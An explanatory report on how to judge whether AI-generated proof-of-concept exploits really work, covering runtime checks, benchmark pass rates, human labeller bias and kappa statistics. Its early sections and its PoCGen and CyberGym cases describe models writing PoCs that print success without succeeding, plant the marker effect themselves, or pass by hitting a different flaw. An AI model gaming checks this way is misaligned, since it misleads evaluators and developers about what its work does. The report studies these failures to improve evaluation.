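# Judging whether generated exploits really work: manual labels, human bias and runtime checks

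## What it means for a generated exploit to work

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to do harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) divide this harm into loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone makes changes without permission) and availability (the program stops serving its users). The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international programme that gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities an identifier and a public record, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities, which assign the identifiers, are often the makers of the affected software.

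A CVE record describes a flaw in words. A proof-of-concept exploit, or PoC, is a program or an input meant to demonstrate that an attacker can use the flaw. Developers use PoCs to find the faulty code and to test whether a repair holds. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 13 public databases and found no PoC for 78.9% of 234,982 CVE entries. Existing PoCs can also be hard to run. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from the published reports and could reproduce only 42 directly, mainly because the software environment was hard to rebuild or the report was incomplete.

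Language models now write PoCs in bulk. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, gives an AI agent the faulty source code and a description of the flaw and asks for a PoC. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported success on about 20% of tasks for the best combinations of model and agent software. By November 2026, the model GLM-5.3 had passed 85.3% in a run analysed in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026). A pass means that an automatic test accepted the PoC, which does not establish that the PoC exploits the flaw.

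A generated PoC is often a complete program in which the model writes both the attack and the message saying that it worked, and the message need not depend on the attack's result. The program can print it after the attack has failed, or can itself create the file that the attack was supposed to create. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) found PoCs of both kinds. This can happen without any bad intent, because a model asked for a program that ends in a success message can easily write one that just prints the message.

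### What a labeller has to decide

Take an invented case. A library unpacks archive files, and a CVE record states that a specially made archive can cause it to write files outside the folder the user chose. A model writes a PoC, the PoC runs, and its output announces that a file has appeared where none should be. A labeller, meaning a person who decides by inspection whether a PoC is genuine, then has five things to find out:

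- Did the claimed effect occur? The file is either there or it isn't, and the PoC's own output is poor evidence.
- Did the target's own code cause it? The PoC may have written the file directly, or may contain its own imitation of the unpacking routine and attack that.
- Was it the flaw described? The library may have a second fault in some other function, with a similar result.
- Could an attacker supply that input? A stranger can send an archive by email. A stranger usually can't call the library's internal functions or change its owner's settings.
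- Is the behaviour a flaw at all? If the library offers a documented option to unpack anywhere on the disk, and the PoC switches it on, the library has done what its caller asked.

A sufficiently detailed recording of the run will show whether the file exists and which code wrote it. The other questions require interpretation, and the organizations that assign CVE identifiers face them too. The CVE Program distinguishes flaws by whether each could be fixed independently, and recommends a single identifier when the assigning organization is unsure. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, written for a family of programming languages, require that an outside party have a realistic way to reach the flaw, and exclude anything that depends on calling internal functions directly. Under those criteria, a function that crashes on invalid input has an ordinary bug, not a vulnerability, unless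 someone can cause the crash across a trust boundary, the line between the people a program trusts and everyone else.

Intended use is probably the hardest of the five. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, but the Program warns that decisions about insecure default settings are complicated and disputed. An authority that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign the identifier anyway, and it may later reject a published record if it finds that no vulnerability existed. A labeller therefore judges a PoC against a record that is itself a judgement, and an occasional PoC will fail because there was no vulnerability to exploit.

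### What a runtime check can settle

A runtime check, also called an oracle, a validator, a verifier or a grader, is an automatic test that runs the PoC and looks for a predefined sign of success. Before the run, the evaluators plant something, such as a file with known contents in a folder that the target program should never touch. They then run the PoC in an isolated copy of the system, and the check tests whether anything opened the file.

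This is good evidence that the claimed effect occurred, takes little effort, and treats every PoC alike. But it doesn't show that the target's own code was responsible if something else could have produced the sign. If the PoC and the target run as one program on one machine, the PoC can open the file itself, so the evaluators need a trace of which code ran. A trace can show, for instance, whether the run reached the sink, the place in the program where attacker-controlled input does the harm. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system for finding vulnerabilities and proving them exploitable that keeps the PoC and the target separate. The model that writes the exploit reaches the target only over a network, and the check inspects the state of the target's environment, so printing a message is not enough to pass.

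This kind of check largely leaves the remaining questions unanswered. An opened file does not show which flaw let the attacker in. A PoC that works over a network does demonstrate one route for an attacker, but only in the configuration the evaluators built. A planted sign also cannot distinguish abuse from intended use, because a function meant to run commands will run the planted command too. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) therefore treats passing its checks as necessary but not sufficient.

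A check can accept a PoC that does not exploit the intended flaw (a false positive) or reject one that does (a false negative). A false negative may occur when the exploit does its damage in a way that does not trigger the planted sign.

Even when no one labels the individual PoCs, someone still has to decide whether the check is sound. In *Antiproof*, model agents and people review a smaller set of trusted checks in advance, one for each capability an attacker might gain, instead of reviewing each candidate. This saves a great deal of labour, but one oversight in a check can make every verdict that depends on it unreliable. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a later exploit generator, reuses the checks from PoCGen but corrects one that had let false positives through.

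### Comparing the vulnerable program with the patched one

The flaws that CyberGym covers are all memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs. The evaluators build each program with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler inserts at risky operations. If such an operation goes wrong, the check crashes the program and produces a diagnostic report. The PoC is an input file that the evaluators feed to the program before and after the repair. They count a success if the file crashes the old version but not the new one.

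An input file cannot print a success message, so a sanitizer crash is fairly direct evidence both that the effect occurred and that the target's code produced it. The patch is some evidence that the maintainers saw the behaviour as a flaw. It remains unclear whether an outsider could get the file to a program in real use. The comparison also seems to show which vulnerability the file triggers. Wang and colleagues write that a PoC that meets both conditions "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses".

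Ding and Wu show that this does not follow. The two versions can differ by several repairs, and a PoC for any of the repaired flaws will pass. In one task, the intended flaw was in how HarfBuzz, a text layout library, reads a certain kind of font table. GLM-5.3's PoC contained no such table. It crashed a different parser by triggering a real defect there, and it passed because the newer version also included an unrelated repair to that parser.

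To see how often this happens, Ding and Wu compared the crash from each of the 1,286 accepted PoCs with the task's reference crash report. If the error type and the first three functions in the stack trace matched, they assumed the flaw was the same. In nearly all other cases with a usable crash report, a language model read the source code and judged whether the two crashes had a common cause. This procedure attributed 89 PoCs to a different flaw and found too little evidence to judge 10 more. Counting those 99 as failures lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. No person independently validated the verdicts, so 89 is an estimate from one imperfect method and could be too high or too low.

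Whether an exploit works also depends on what "the intended flaw" means. In 110 of the 1,507 tasks, the description and the patch pointed to one defect and the reference crash to another. The agent saw the description but not the crash report. Among accepted PoCs for those tasks, 28 of 70 triggered something other than the reference flaw, compared with 39 of 1,052 for tasks in which Ding and Wu found no inconsistency. Some of the 28 may have done exactly what the description asked, so calling them false positives depends partly on choosing the reference crash over the description as the target.

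The comparison can also reject a PoC that triggers the intended flaw. For rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images, the patch added a missing limit to the code for red and blue pixels but left the code for green pixels unchanged. GLM-5.3's PoC crashed the old version in the right place, but the check rejected it because it also crashed the patched version, apparently through the green pixels. In the run, 149 PoCs crashed both versions, and Ding and Wu's procedure classified 20 of them as having hit the intended flaw in the old one.

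*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) points out that such a double crash means either that the patch is incomplete or that the PoC has found a flaw the patch does not cover. A PoC that fails the benchmark can still be useful. Wang and colleagues traced 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities to PoCs that agents had written while trying to reproduce other vulnerabilities.

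### Counting the mistakes

People usually measure a check's errors by inspecting its results, but they seldom inspect all of them. Partial verification means inspecting only the results the check accepted, or only those it rejected, which misses any errors in the other group. A labeller who inspects only accepted PoCs can lower the success count but not raise it, because they never see working PoCs that the check rejected.

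Labellers also make mistakes, and a total can hide them. In a hypothetical example, a check accepts 100 PoCs, of which 80 are genuine. A labeller reviews all 100, wrongly accepts 5 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 good ones. The labeller therefore counts 81 genuine PoCs, only one more than the true number, despite making 9 mistakes.

| | Labeller accepts | Labeller rejects | Total |
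|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Not genuine | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The labeller reports 81 working exploits, and 80 actually work. The count is close even though nine labels are wrong, because five failing exploits were labelled as working and four working ones were labelled as failing. These errors may not matter much for an overall success rate, but they matter to a developer who receives one of the five failing exploits. The count would also still be 81 if the check had rejected ten other working exploits before the labeller saw them.

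Cohen's kappa measures agreement label by label, after subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers normally use kappa to compare two labellers, but it works equally well for comparing one labeller with the truth when the truth is known. In the example, observed agreement is (76 + 15) / 100 = 0.91. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the labeller still accepted 81% of PoCs and rejected 19%, but did so at random. A PoC would then be genuine and accepted with probability 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.648, and bad and rejected with probability 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.038, for a total of 0.686. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686), or about 0.71.

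Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. In those terms, the labeller made nine errors, compared with the roughly 31 that random labels in these proportions would have produced.

A high kappa shows that two labellers agree, but both could still be wrong. Ding and Wu had the same model audit every CyberGym task twice, and the two rounds agreed on 92.9% of them. They do not treat that figure as a measure of accuracy, because the model can make the same mistake in both rounds.

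A low kappa can also mislead, because kappa can fall sharply when one label is rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes 60 eyes that examiners rated "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 (88%), but 52 of those were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. If the same 53 agreements are split almost evenly between the two labels, kappa rises to 0.77. When nearly every item gets the same label, the agreement expected by chance is already high, so raters have little room to exceed it.

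Exploit labelling can easily end up in this situation, because few of the PoCs that a good runtime check accepts are bad. Suppose that 96 of the 100 accepted PoCs in the invented example had been genuine, and that the labeller, about as careful as before, wrongly cleared one of the four bad ones and wrongly rejected five good ones. Agreement would rise from 91% to 94%, but kappa would fall from 0.71 to about 0.47. A kappa for such a sample means little without the table of counts behind it. Small samples also add uncertainty. For two obstetricians who agreed on 17 of 20 heart-rate traces, Vanbelle and colleagues calculate a kappa of 0.69 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.00.

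## One author labels every exploit: PoCGen

PoCGen writes exploits for packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Simsek and colleagues tested it on 560 known vulnerabilities from SecBench.js, a benchmark of vulnerable npm packages. Only 179 of the 560 vulnerability reports included a proof-of-concept exploit. For each vulnerability, PoCGen gives a language model the report and the relevant source code, runs the model's exploit, and applies a runtime check. If the exploit fails, PoCGen adds details of the failed run to the prompt and tries again, up to 30 times. One author then inspects the exploits that pass and decides whether each is genuine.

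The study exists in two versions with different results. In June 2025, Simsek and colleagues counted 432 successes (77%) with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The July 2026 version reports an average of 395 (71%) over three runs with the newer GPT-5-mini. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the later version also describes the checks differently and holds PoCs to a written standard.

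In the June 2025 version, the labeller found 23 false positives. If those 23 are separate from the 432 successes, as the wording suggests, the checks accepted 455 PoCs and the labeller rejected 5% of them. Simsek and colleagues acknowledged that manual labelling "can introduce human bias", but did not discuss it further.

The labels could be biased, because the labeller was one of PoCGen's developers and knew that every PoC had already passed the checks. The paper's main result depends on these labels. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong. If the labeller had missed half of the false positives, the success rate would drop from 77% to 73%, still more than twice the 32% that Explode.js, an earlier tool based on conventional program analysis, achieved on the same flaws. The share of accepted PoCs that don't work would double from 5% to 10%. Labelling errors could therefore substantially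 change the false-positive rate but are unlikely to change which tool does better.

SecBench.js probably also makes labelling easier, because its creators included only flaws that a single input can trigger and for which they could write an exploit within an hour.

### What the checks look for

PoCGen handles five types of flaw and has a runtime check for each. The language model picks the type from the vulnerability report, which determines the check PoCGen applies. If the model picks the wrong type, the PoC has to produce the wrong effect to pass.

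- Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder that a program should stay in. The evidence is that the package reached a file it should not have touched; in one published example, this is a marker file at the top of the file system. Reaching the file proves little if the PoC itself gave the package permission to work anywhere on the disk.
- Prototype pollution exploits the way JavaScript objects inherit properties from a shared parent object. An attacker who adds a property to the parent can change how objects behave throughout the program. PoCGen checks whether a particular property has appeared there. The property looks the same whether the package or the PoC added it.
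- Command injection occurs when a package passes an attacker's text to the operating system's command line. PoCGen checks whether one particular harmless program ran. A PoC that started this program itself would leave the same sign.
- Code injection occurs when a package executes an attacker's text as JavaScript. The sign is an unusual function call that few packages have any reason to make. The June 2025 version also searches the PoC's source code and rejects it if it makes that call directly. A search of this kind can miss a PoC that makes the call in a roundabout way.
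- Regular-expression denial of service, or ReDoS, uses an input that takes a text-matching pattern extremely long to process, so that the program freezes. The June 2025 version accepts a PoC if a single text-handling function runs for more than 1.5 seconds. A harmless pattern could cross that line if the input is long enough, and a dangerous one could stay below it on a fast machine.

Park's *Verification and Classification of Exploits for Node.js Vulnerabilities* describes a real example of the weakness in the prototype-pollution check. The exploit targets a package called sahmat and comes from SecBench.js itself, whose exploits people wrote by hand. JavaScript evaluates a function's arguments before calling the function. One of the arguments in the sahmat exploit was an instruction that added the property to the shared object, so the pollution was complete before any of the vulnerable code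 ran. The benchmark's check accepted the exploit because it examined only the program's final state.

The 2026 version of PoCGen also checks the call stack, which is the list of functions that have started but not yet finished at a given moment. If the package's function is on that list when the sign appears, the package was at least involved, which was not true of the sahmat exploit. But many packages normally accept a function from their caller and run it. If the PoC supplies such a function and that function does the harm, the package is on the stack even though it worked as intended.

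An exploit's call stack can include the right package even when the exploit triggers the wrong flaw. Park compared three exploits for a prototype-pollution flaw in hoek, a package of helper functions. The CVE record names two vulnerable functions, and both lead to a sink on line 137 of the same file. The exploits from SecBench.js and Explode.js reached that line. PoCGen's exploit called a third function with a similar name and reached line 221, which Park counts as a different vulnerability. All three exploits added the same property to the shared object. A call-stack check would catch the difference if it required one of the functions named in the record, but not if it accepted whichever function the language model had identified as vulnerable.

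PoCGen's last check, already part of the June 2025 version, is a model judge. The language model reads the PoC and decides whether it triggers the reported vulnerability. This could catch an exploit like the one for hoek, since the function names differ. However, the same model also wrote the exploit and chose the function to attack, so if it misread the report then, it may well misread it again. The judge can also reject a good PoC.

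PoCGen can try repeatedly to pass these checks, and it stops at the first PoC that passes. In the June 2025 version, only 36% of the successful PoCs came from the first attempt, and the average success took almost four rounds of refinement. If a flaw is hard to exploit properly, each further round gives the model another chance to produce a PoC that passes for the wrong reason.

### A working exploit that the check would reject

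Simsek and colleagues state in the 2026 version that their checks have no false negatives "by definition", apparently because they define a successful exploit as one that produces the sign. A command-injection PoC that does not run the marker program would therefore count as a failure, whatever else it did.

Their own example of gitblame, a package that shows who last changed each line of a file, counts against this. The package splits a file path supplied by its caller into a folder and a file name, then puts the file name into a command without cleaning it, which is a real flaw. But PoCGen's check requires the PoC to run a program whose location contains slashes, and the package splits the path at its last slash. According to Simsek and colleagues, the required command cannot get through this step unchanged, and PoCGen failed even after several refinements.

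SecBench.js has a simple working exploit for the same flaw. The exploit creates a file in the current folder and needs no slash. PoCGen's check would reject it because the marker program never runs. This is a false negative in the ordinary sense, since the exploit demonstrates a flaw that an attacker can use. The claim holds only if "exploit" means "something that passes the check", and then it gives no information about how many usable exploits the check rejects.

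The June 2025 version includes two more command-injection flaws that Explode.js exploited and PoCGen did not. One has a simple exploit, but running the marker program takes a much more complicated one, which the model never managed to write. The other is in a package that terminates running processes, and PoCGen's input terminated the command line itself before the marker program could run. These two are not clearly false negatives, because PoCGen may never have written a working exploit for the check to reject. But requiring the marker program to run made the model's task harder than an attacker's would be.

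Cases like these lower PoCGen's success rate, and the labeller, who inspected only accepted PoCs, could not correct for them.

### What written criteria settle

In June 2025, PoCGen defined a false positive as a PoC that passed the checks but did not trigger the vulnerability through the vulnerable function. This definition leaves a lot to the labeller's judgment, such as whether to count a PoC that works only when a file with a very strange name is already on the disk, or that first replaces a built-in JavaScript function. A labeller working alone might judge such cases differently on the tenth PoC and the four-hundredth, and readers could not detect the inconsistency.

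The 2026 version adds written criteria for a false positive. These make a labeller more consistent, because the labeller can apply the same rule to similar cases. They also let outsiders dispute a particular rule, which is much easier than disputing several hundred separate judgements.

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) presents LLMVD.js, a system of LLM agents that looks for flaws in npm packages without being given a vulnerability report and writes PoCs for the flaws it finds. Its runtime checks look for side effects. Ni and colleagues chose these checks partly to avoid relying on manual inspection, but they then also inspected the accepted PoCs by hand.

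They used five written criteria. A PoC is a false positive if it:

- creates a new weakness in the environment, for instance by redefining a built-in function;
- depends on an implausible file name or changes the system's environment variables;
- avoids the package's public functions and uses internal code, tests or example scripts;
- commits prototype pollution by handing the package JavaScript's shared built-in object, which an attacker normally cannot supply;
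- needs an outside tool such as a web browser, even if the PoC imitates what the tool would do.

On packages with known vulnerable code, Ni and colleagues rejected the PoCs for 69 packages that had passed LLMVD.js's checks. They rejected those for 34 of the packages because of the rule about the shared built-in object. The number of successes therefore depends on discretion in choosing the rules rather than in labeling each PoC. Someone who considered the shared-object rule too strict could count up to 34 more successes while agreeing with Ni and colleagues about what each of those PoCs did.

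Applying the criteria also takes judgement. Two careful people could disagree about whether an assumption about a file name is too strong to be realistic. Simsek and colleagues do not say who wrote PoCGen's criteria or whether a second person applied them. If the labeller wrote them alone, the criteria may simply make that person's leanings more consistent. Having a second person apply the same criteria independently would show how much room they leave for judgement.

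Inspection also rejected a much larger share of results for recently published packages than for benchmark packages. On two public benchmarks, LLMVD.js's checks accepted PoCs for 490 packages, and 433 (88%) passed inspection. Ni and colleagues then ran it on 260 recently published npm packages, chosen because their code contained suspicious patterns. The checks accepted PoCs for 84 of these packages, and 36 (43%) passed inspection. For path traversal, inspection reduced the number from 37 to 6.

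This difference is expected, because every benchmark package contains a known flaw, which is a likely cause if the right effect occurs. An arbitrary package may contain no flaw, yet a model can still produce the effect artificially after repeated attempts. Ni and colleagues call their criteria conservative, and some of the 48 packages they excluded may have real vulnerabilities. Even so, the 5% of false positives in PoCGen's first study is a poor guide to how many a labeller would find in packages without a known flaw.

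Park's approach would replace part of this inspection with a more detailed record of the run. It places hooks, small pieces of monitoring code, on the functions that can serve as sinks. When a PoC triggers one, the hook records the function, its arguments, and the file and line that called it. Park sorts exploits by whether the sink was in the target package, in another package it depends on, or in the exploit itself, with a fourth group for exploits that triggered no sink. The sahmat exploit belongs to the third group, in which the exploit itself causes the effect.

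This identifies the responsible code for the four types of flaw that Park covers, which do not include path traversal. It cannot always show whether the PoC hit the intended flaw, because many vulnerability reports do not give the exact location of the sink. A PoC that passes the shared built-in object to a package may well reach the right line, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could have done the same.

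### A file that may never have left its folder

One of PoCGen's published exploits shows how hard that kind of decision can be. It targets tar-fs, an npm package that packs and unpacks archive files. According to *CVE-2024-12905 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a malicious archive can make tar-fs write files "outside the intended extraction directory".

Simsek and colleagues print PoCGen's exploit for this flaw in their paper. They also report that five PoCs from PoCGen have been added to vulnerability reports in GitHub's public advisory database, and this appears to be one of them. CERT.dk's *GHSA-pq67-2wwv-3xjx* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory from May 2025, has no PoC in its description. CIRCL's *GHSA-pq67-2wwv-3xjx* (2025), a copy from late September, includes PoCGen's exploit.

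The PoC creates an archive with one ordinary file in it and has tar-fs unpack the archive. It sets the extraction directory to the root of the file system, the top folder that contains every other folder on the disk, so the file ends up there.

The file seems to have stayed inside the directory the caller chose. It went where a correct unpacker would have put it. No PoC that chooses the root as the target directory could show a file escaping, because nothing on the disk lies outside the root. NVD also lists following links, which are archive entries that point to another location, as part of the flaw, but this archive contains no links.

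This is an inference from reading the PoC alongside the advisory, and neither Simsek and colleagues nor GitHub has reported it. Running the PoC against a repaired version of tar-fs would give good evidence either way. If the file still appears in the top folder, the PoC shows normal unpacking. In the newest series, the test would need version 3.0.8 or later to be sure of including the fix, because NVD lists 3.0.8 as the fixed release and GitLab lists 3.0.7.

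If the inference is right, it is easy to see how the PoC got through. The marker file appeared where the runtime check expected it, and the code of tar-fs wrote it, so a call-stack check would not have rejected the PoC. To a model judge or a person, the PoC looks like an attack. Its comments describe the archive entry as malicious and the PoC as bypassing a file-type check, although the option it sets appears only to control which files tar-fs skips. Only the choice of extraction directory matters, and a labeller looking for a file in a forbidden place could easily miss it.

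The mistake could also mislead a developer who used this PoC to test a repair. The file would appear in the top folder again, and the developer might conclude that the repair had failed.

### A corrected check and a lower score

In July 2026, *PoCEvolve* presented an exploit generator built on PoCGen's code. Its developers examined the runtime checks by hand and found that the one for command injection accepted false positives. They corrected it and reported the problem to Simsek and colleagues. Using the corrected check and GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the June 2025 version, they found that PoCGen succeeded on 64.6% of 559 flaws, or about 361, compared with 432 in the original study.

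The missing 71 could have been false positives that PoCGen's labeller had accepted, but the numbers don't prove it. The benchmark has 90 command-injection flaws, and PoCGen had originally succeeded on more than 83% of them, or about 75. PoCEvolve also tested PoCGen on a smaller set that included 28 command-injection flaws, giving it the code change that fixed each flaw instead of a vulnerability report. With GPT-4o-mini, PoCGen produced no command-injection PoC that the corrected check accepted.

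But the two studies differ in too many ways for the check or the labels alone to explain the gap. The earlier figure of 432 counts the PoCs left after a person inspected those the check had accepted, while the newer figure of 361 counts everything the corrected check accepted. The earlier check accepted 455 PoCs before inspection, so the gap between the two checks is 94, not 71.

A stricter check also changes the search. When it rejects a PoC that the old check would have accepted, the model gets another attempt, which may produce a genuine exploit or use up the budget. The PoCEvolve evaluation also used different hardware and ran ten experiments in parallel, which could affect a check based on timing, like the one for ReDoS. Chance is a less likely explanation, since results varied little across three repeated runs. To separate the remaining causes, someone would have to apply the corrected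 check to the original 455 PoCs and label them again.

Ni and colleagues reran PoCGen with GPT-5-mini on 299 of the SecBench.js flaws, leaving out ReDoS and allowing up to three runs for each flaw. The automatic checks accepted 278 PoCs, of which 253 passed manual inspection.

| Study | Model | Flaws | Successes | How a PoC counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simsek and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 560 | 432 (77%) | Checks, then one author's inspection |
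| Simsek and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 560 | 395 (71%), mean of three runs | Checks, then one author's inspection with written criteria |
| *PoCEvolve* | GPT-4o-mini | 559 | about 361 (64.6%) | Checks only, with the command-injection check corrected |
| Ni and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 299, no ReDoS | 253 (85%) | Checks, then manual inspection with five criteria |

In this rerun, the checks accepted 63 command-injection PoCs, and Ni and colleagues rejected only one of them. This makes it harder to believe that nearly all of PoCGen's original command-injection successes were false. But a newer model may rarely benefit from the defect in the check, Ni and colleagues may have run a release of PoCGen without the defect, or they may have overlooked the same problem as PoCGen's own labeller.

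Of the 25 PoCs that Ni and colleagues rejected on inspection, 19 were for prototype pollution, where the number accepted fell from 93 to 74. PoCEvolve's developers corrected only the command-injection check, so their 64.6% may still include prototype-pollution PoCs that Ni and colleagues would have rejected.

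## How people's judgements vary: studies of raters

A labeller's random mistakes partly cancel in the total. Mistakes that lean one way (bias) don't, and inspecting more PoCs doesn't help.

Labels could be biased or erratic because the definition of success is unclear, or because labellers differ on what an attacker can control, want their own tool to do well, anchor on a verdict or explanation they saw earlier, or are tired or short of time. Researchers have studied all of these causes to some extent, but mostly in people judging things other than exploits, such as severity scores, written answers, patches or patients.

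### Unclear definitions

If the definition of a working exploit leaves a case open, each labeller has to fill the gap with a rule of their own.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) for 100 known flaws in web applications. Twenty-six of these were SQL injections, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Zhao and colleagues note that a PoC for such a flaw can count as successful if it merely causes a syntax error in the command, without reading or changing any data. The error is decent evidence that the attacker's text reached the database uncleaned, but it doesn't show that the attacker gains anything. Labellers would therefore disagree about this PoC if some required only proof that the flaw exists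 and others required proof of harm.

Written criteria reduce disagreement, but people can still interpret them differently. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) tested five models on security questions from a university course and from SALLM, a benchmark built on 100 pieces of vulnerable Python code. The models had to identify flaws, explain how an attacker could exploit them, and repair the code. Two of the researchers graded samples of the answers from 1 to 5, using a written description of each grade. Their kappa was 0.41 on 237 course answers and 0.42 on 365 SALLM answers, which means they disagreed nearly 60% as often as they would have by assigning the same mix of grades at random.

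This is poor agreement for people who share a field and a rubric, though the kappas probably make it look worse than it was. An ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no smaller a disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The grades were also bunched near the top, which lowers kappa. The models' average scores on these two sets of questions all lay between 3.6 and 4.9. The rubric also relied on words of degree. An answer earned a 3 if it was generally correct but "superficial", and a 5 if it was thorough and nuanced. A labeller who only has to accept or reject a PoC doesn't have to choose between a 4 and a 5.

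A senior author then settled the differences over the grading criteria, and the graders divided the models' answers among themselves. The two kappas therefore measure agreement before the differences were settled, not the consistency of the final scores, which may be higher.

Ni and colleagues excluded 34 packages under their shared-object rule, and that count is the closest thing to a measurement of how judgements of exploits vary. It doesn't measure how often two labellers using the same definition disagree.

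### What an attacker can control

Labellers may agree on everything a PoC did and still disagree about whether an attacker could have done it. The best evidence on this kind of disagreement is about the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method for rating how severe a vulnerability is. A rater answers eight questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

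Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been rating vulnerabilities with CVSS for an average of six and a half years. Each participant scored four of eight flaws from short written descriptions. Wunder and colleagues chose common types of flaw and focused on three questions that experienced raters had told them often lead to arguments.

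One of these asks where the attacker has to be. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of participants said the attacker could be anywhere on the network, and 30% said the attack was local to the victim's computer. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% chose local and 40% network. The PDF may well arrive by email, but the faulty code runs on the victim's machine and doesn't use the network. The official guidance favours "network" for the Chrome flaw and "local" for the Acrobat one.

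Another question is whether the attack needs the victim to do something. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker leaves a script on a web page, and it runs in the browser of anyone who opens that page. Under the guidance, opening the page counts as doing something, and 58% of participants agreed. The third question, called "scope", is whether the damage spreads beyond the security boundary of the faulty component. One participant wrote of it, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws that Wunder and colleagues examined.

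Participants who had used CVSS for longer did not rate the flaws more accurately, but those who correctly answered more questions about the official documents did. About 30% had never consulted the documents. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy, so Wunder and colleagues mainly blame CVSS's questions and its guidance, which is spread over several documents.

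Deciding whether an outsider could supply a PoC's input is much the same problem as choosing between "network" and "local" in a severity rating. A PoC may need the victim to open a file, or an application to pass a stranger's text to a library function. Whether this is realistic depends on how people use the software, which can't be learned from running the PoC. Ni and colleagues wrote their rules partly to settle such cases. Wunder and colleagues' figures show how much practitioners can disagree on this sort of question, but the figures come from severity ratings. There seems to be no comparable survey in which many people label the same exploits.

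### The same raters, nine months later

Wunder and colleagues also tested whether raters agree with themselves. Nine months after the main survey, they contacted the 115 participants who had agreed to a follow-up, and 59 took part. Each rated four flaws, two new to them and two they had already rated. CVSS scores fall into five bands (none, low, medium, high and critical), and Wunder and colleagues counted how often the band changed between a rater's two ratings of the same flaw.

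| Flaw | Same band | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a browser cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 59 participants, 68% changed the band of at least one flaw. The paper's abstract gives this figure, which is easy to misread as the share of ratings that changed. That share is lower, at 43% (51 of the 118 repeated ratings).

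Participants changed their ratings of the two ordinary vulnerabilities almost as often (25 of 59 ratings) as their ratings of the revealed version number and the missing cookie protection (26 of 59), which many raters doubt are vulnerabilities at all. The type of flaw therefore doesn't explain the changes. The changes also don't seem to come from a few careless people. The share of participants who changed at least one rating was close to the roughly two thirds expected if everyone had been equally likely to change each rating.

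Of the ratings that changed, 24 moved down and 27 moved up, which looks like noise rather than bias. Such noise would have little effect on an average over many flaws, but it makes any one rating a weak guide to what the same person would decide next time.

Severity is a looser judgement than whether an exploit works, so the 43% shouldn't be applied to exploit labels. A severity rating combines eight answers, several of them about how people install and use the software, and changing one can move the score into a different band. For example, an attacker might be able to use a stored cross-site scripting flaw without logging in, but only do limited damage. The CVSS formula scores this flaw 6.1 (medium) if opening the page counts as an action by the victim and 7.2 (high) if it doesn't, and no observation would show which score is right.

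An exploit label concerns one PoC, one flaw and one configuration, and the labeller can run the PoC again. The labeller should give the same answer nine months later about whether a file appeared or which code wrote it. Questions about realistic attackers and intended use are closer to a CVSS rating, and the labeller may well answer them differently the second time. Exploit labels are therefore probably less stable when more of the PoCs depend on such questions.

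### Wanting one's own tool to succeed

Someone who hopes for a result can reach it without cheating. They can look harder for reasons to accept than for reasons to reject, or choose a verdict first and then fit the criteria to it. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study openly chose the verdict first. This person thought a flaw deserved a low score, and got one by stating that the attacker needed physical access to the machine.

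Medicine has the best measurements of this effect, because some clinical trials have two people judge the same outcome, one who knows which treatment the patient received and a "blinded" one who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most were subjective.

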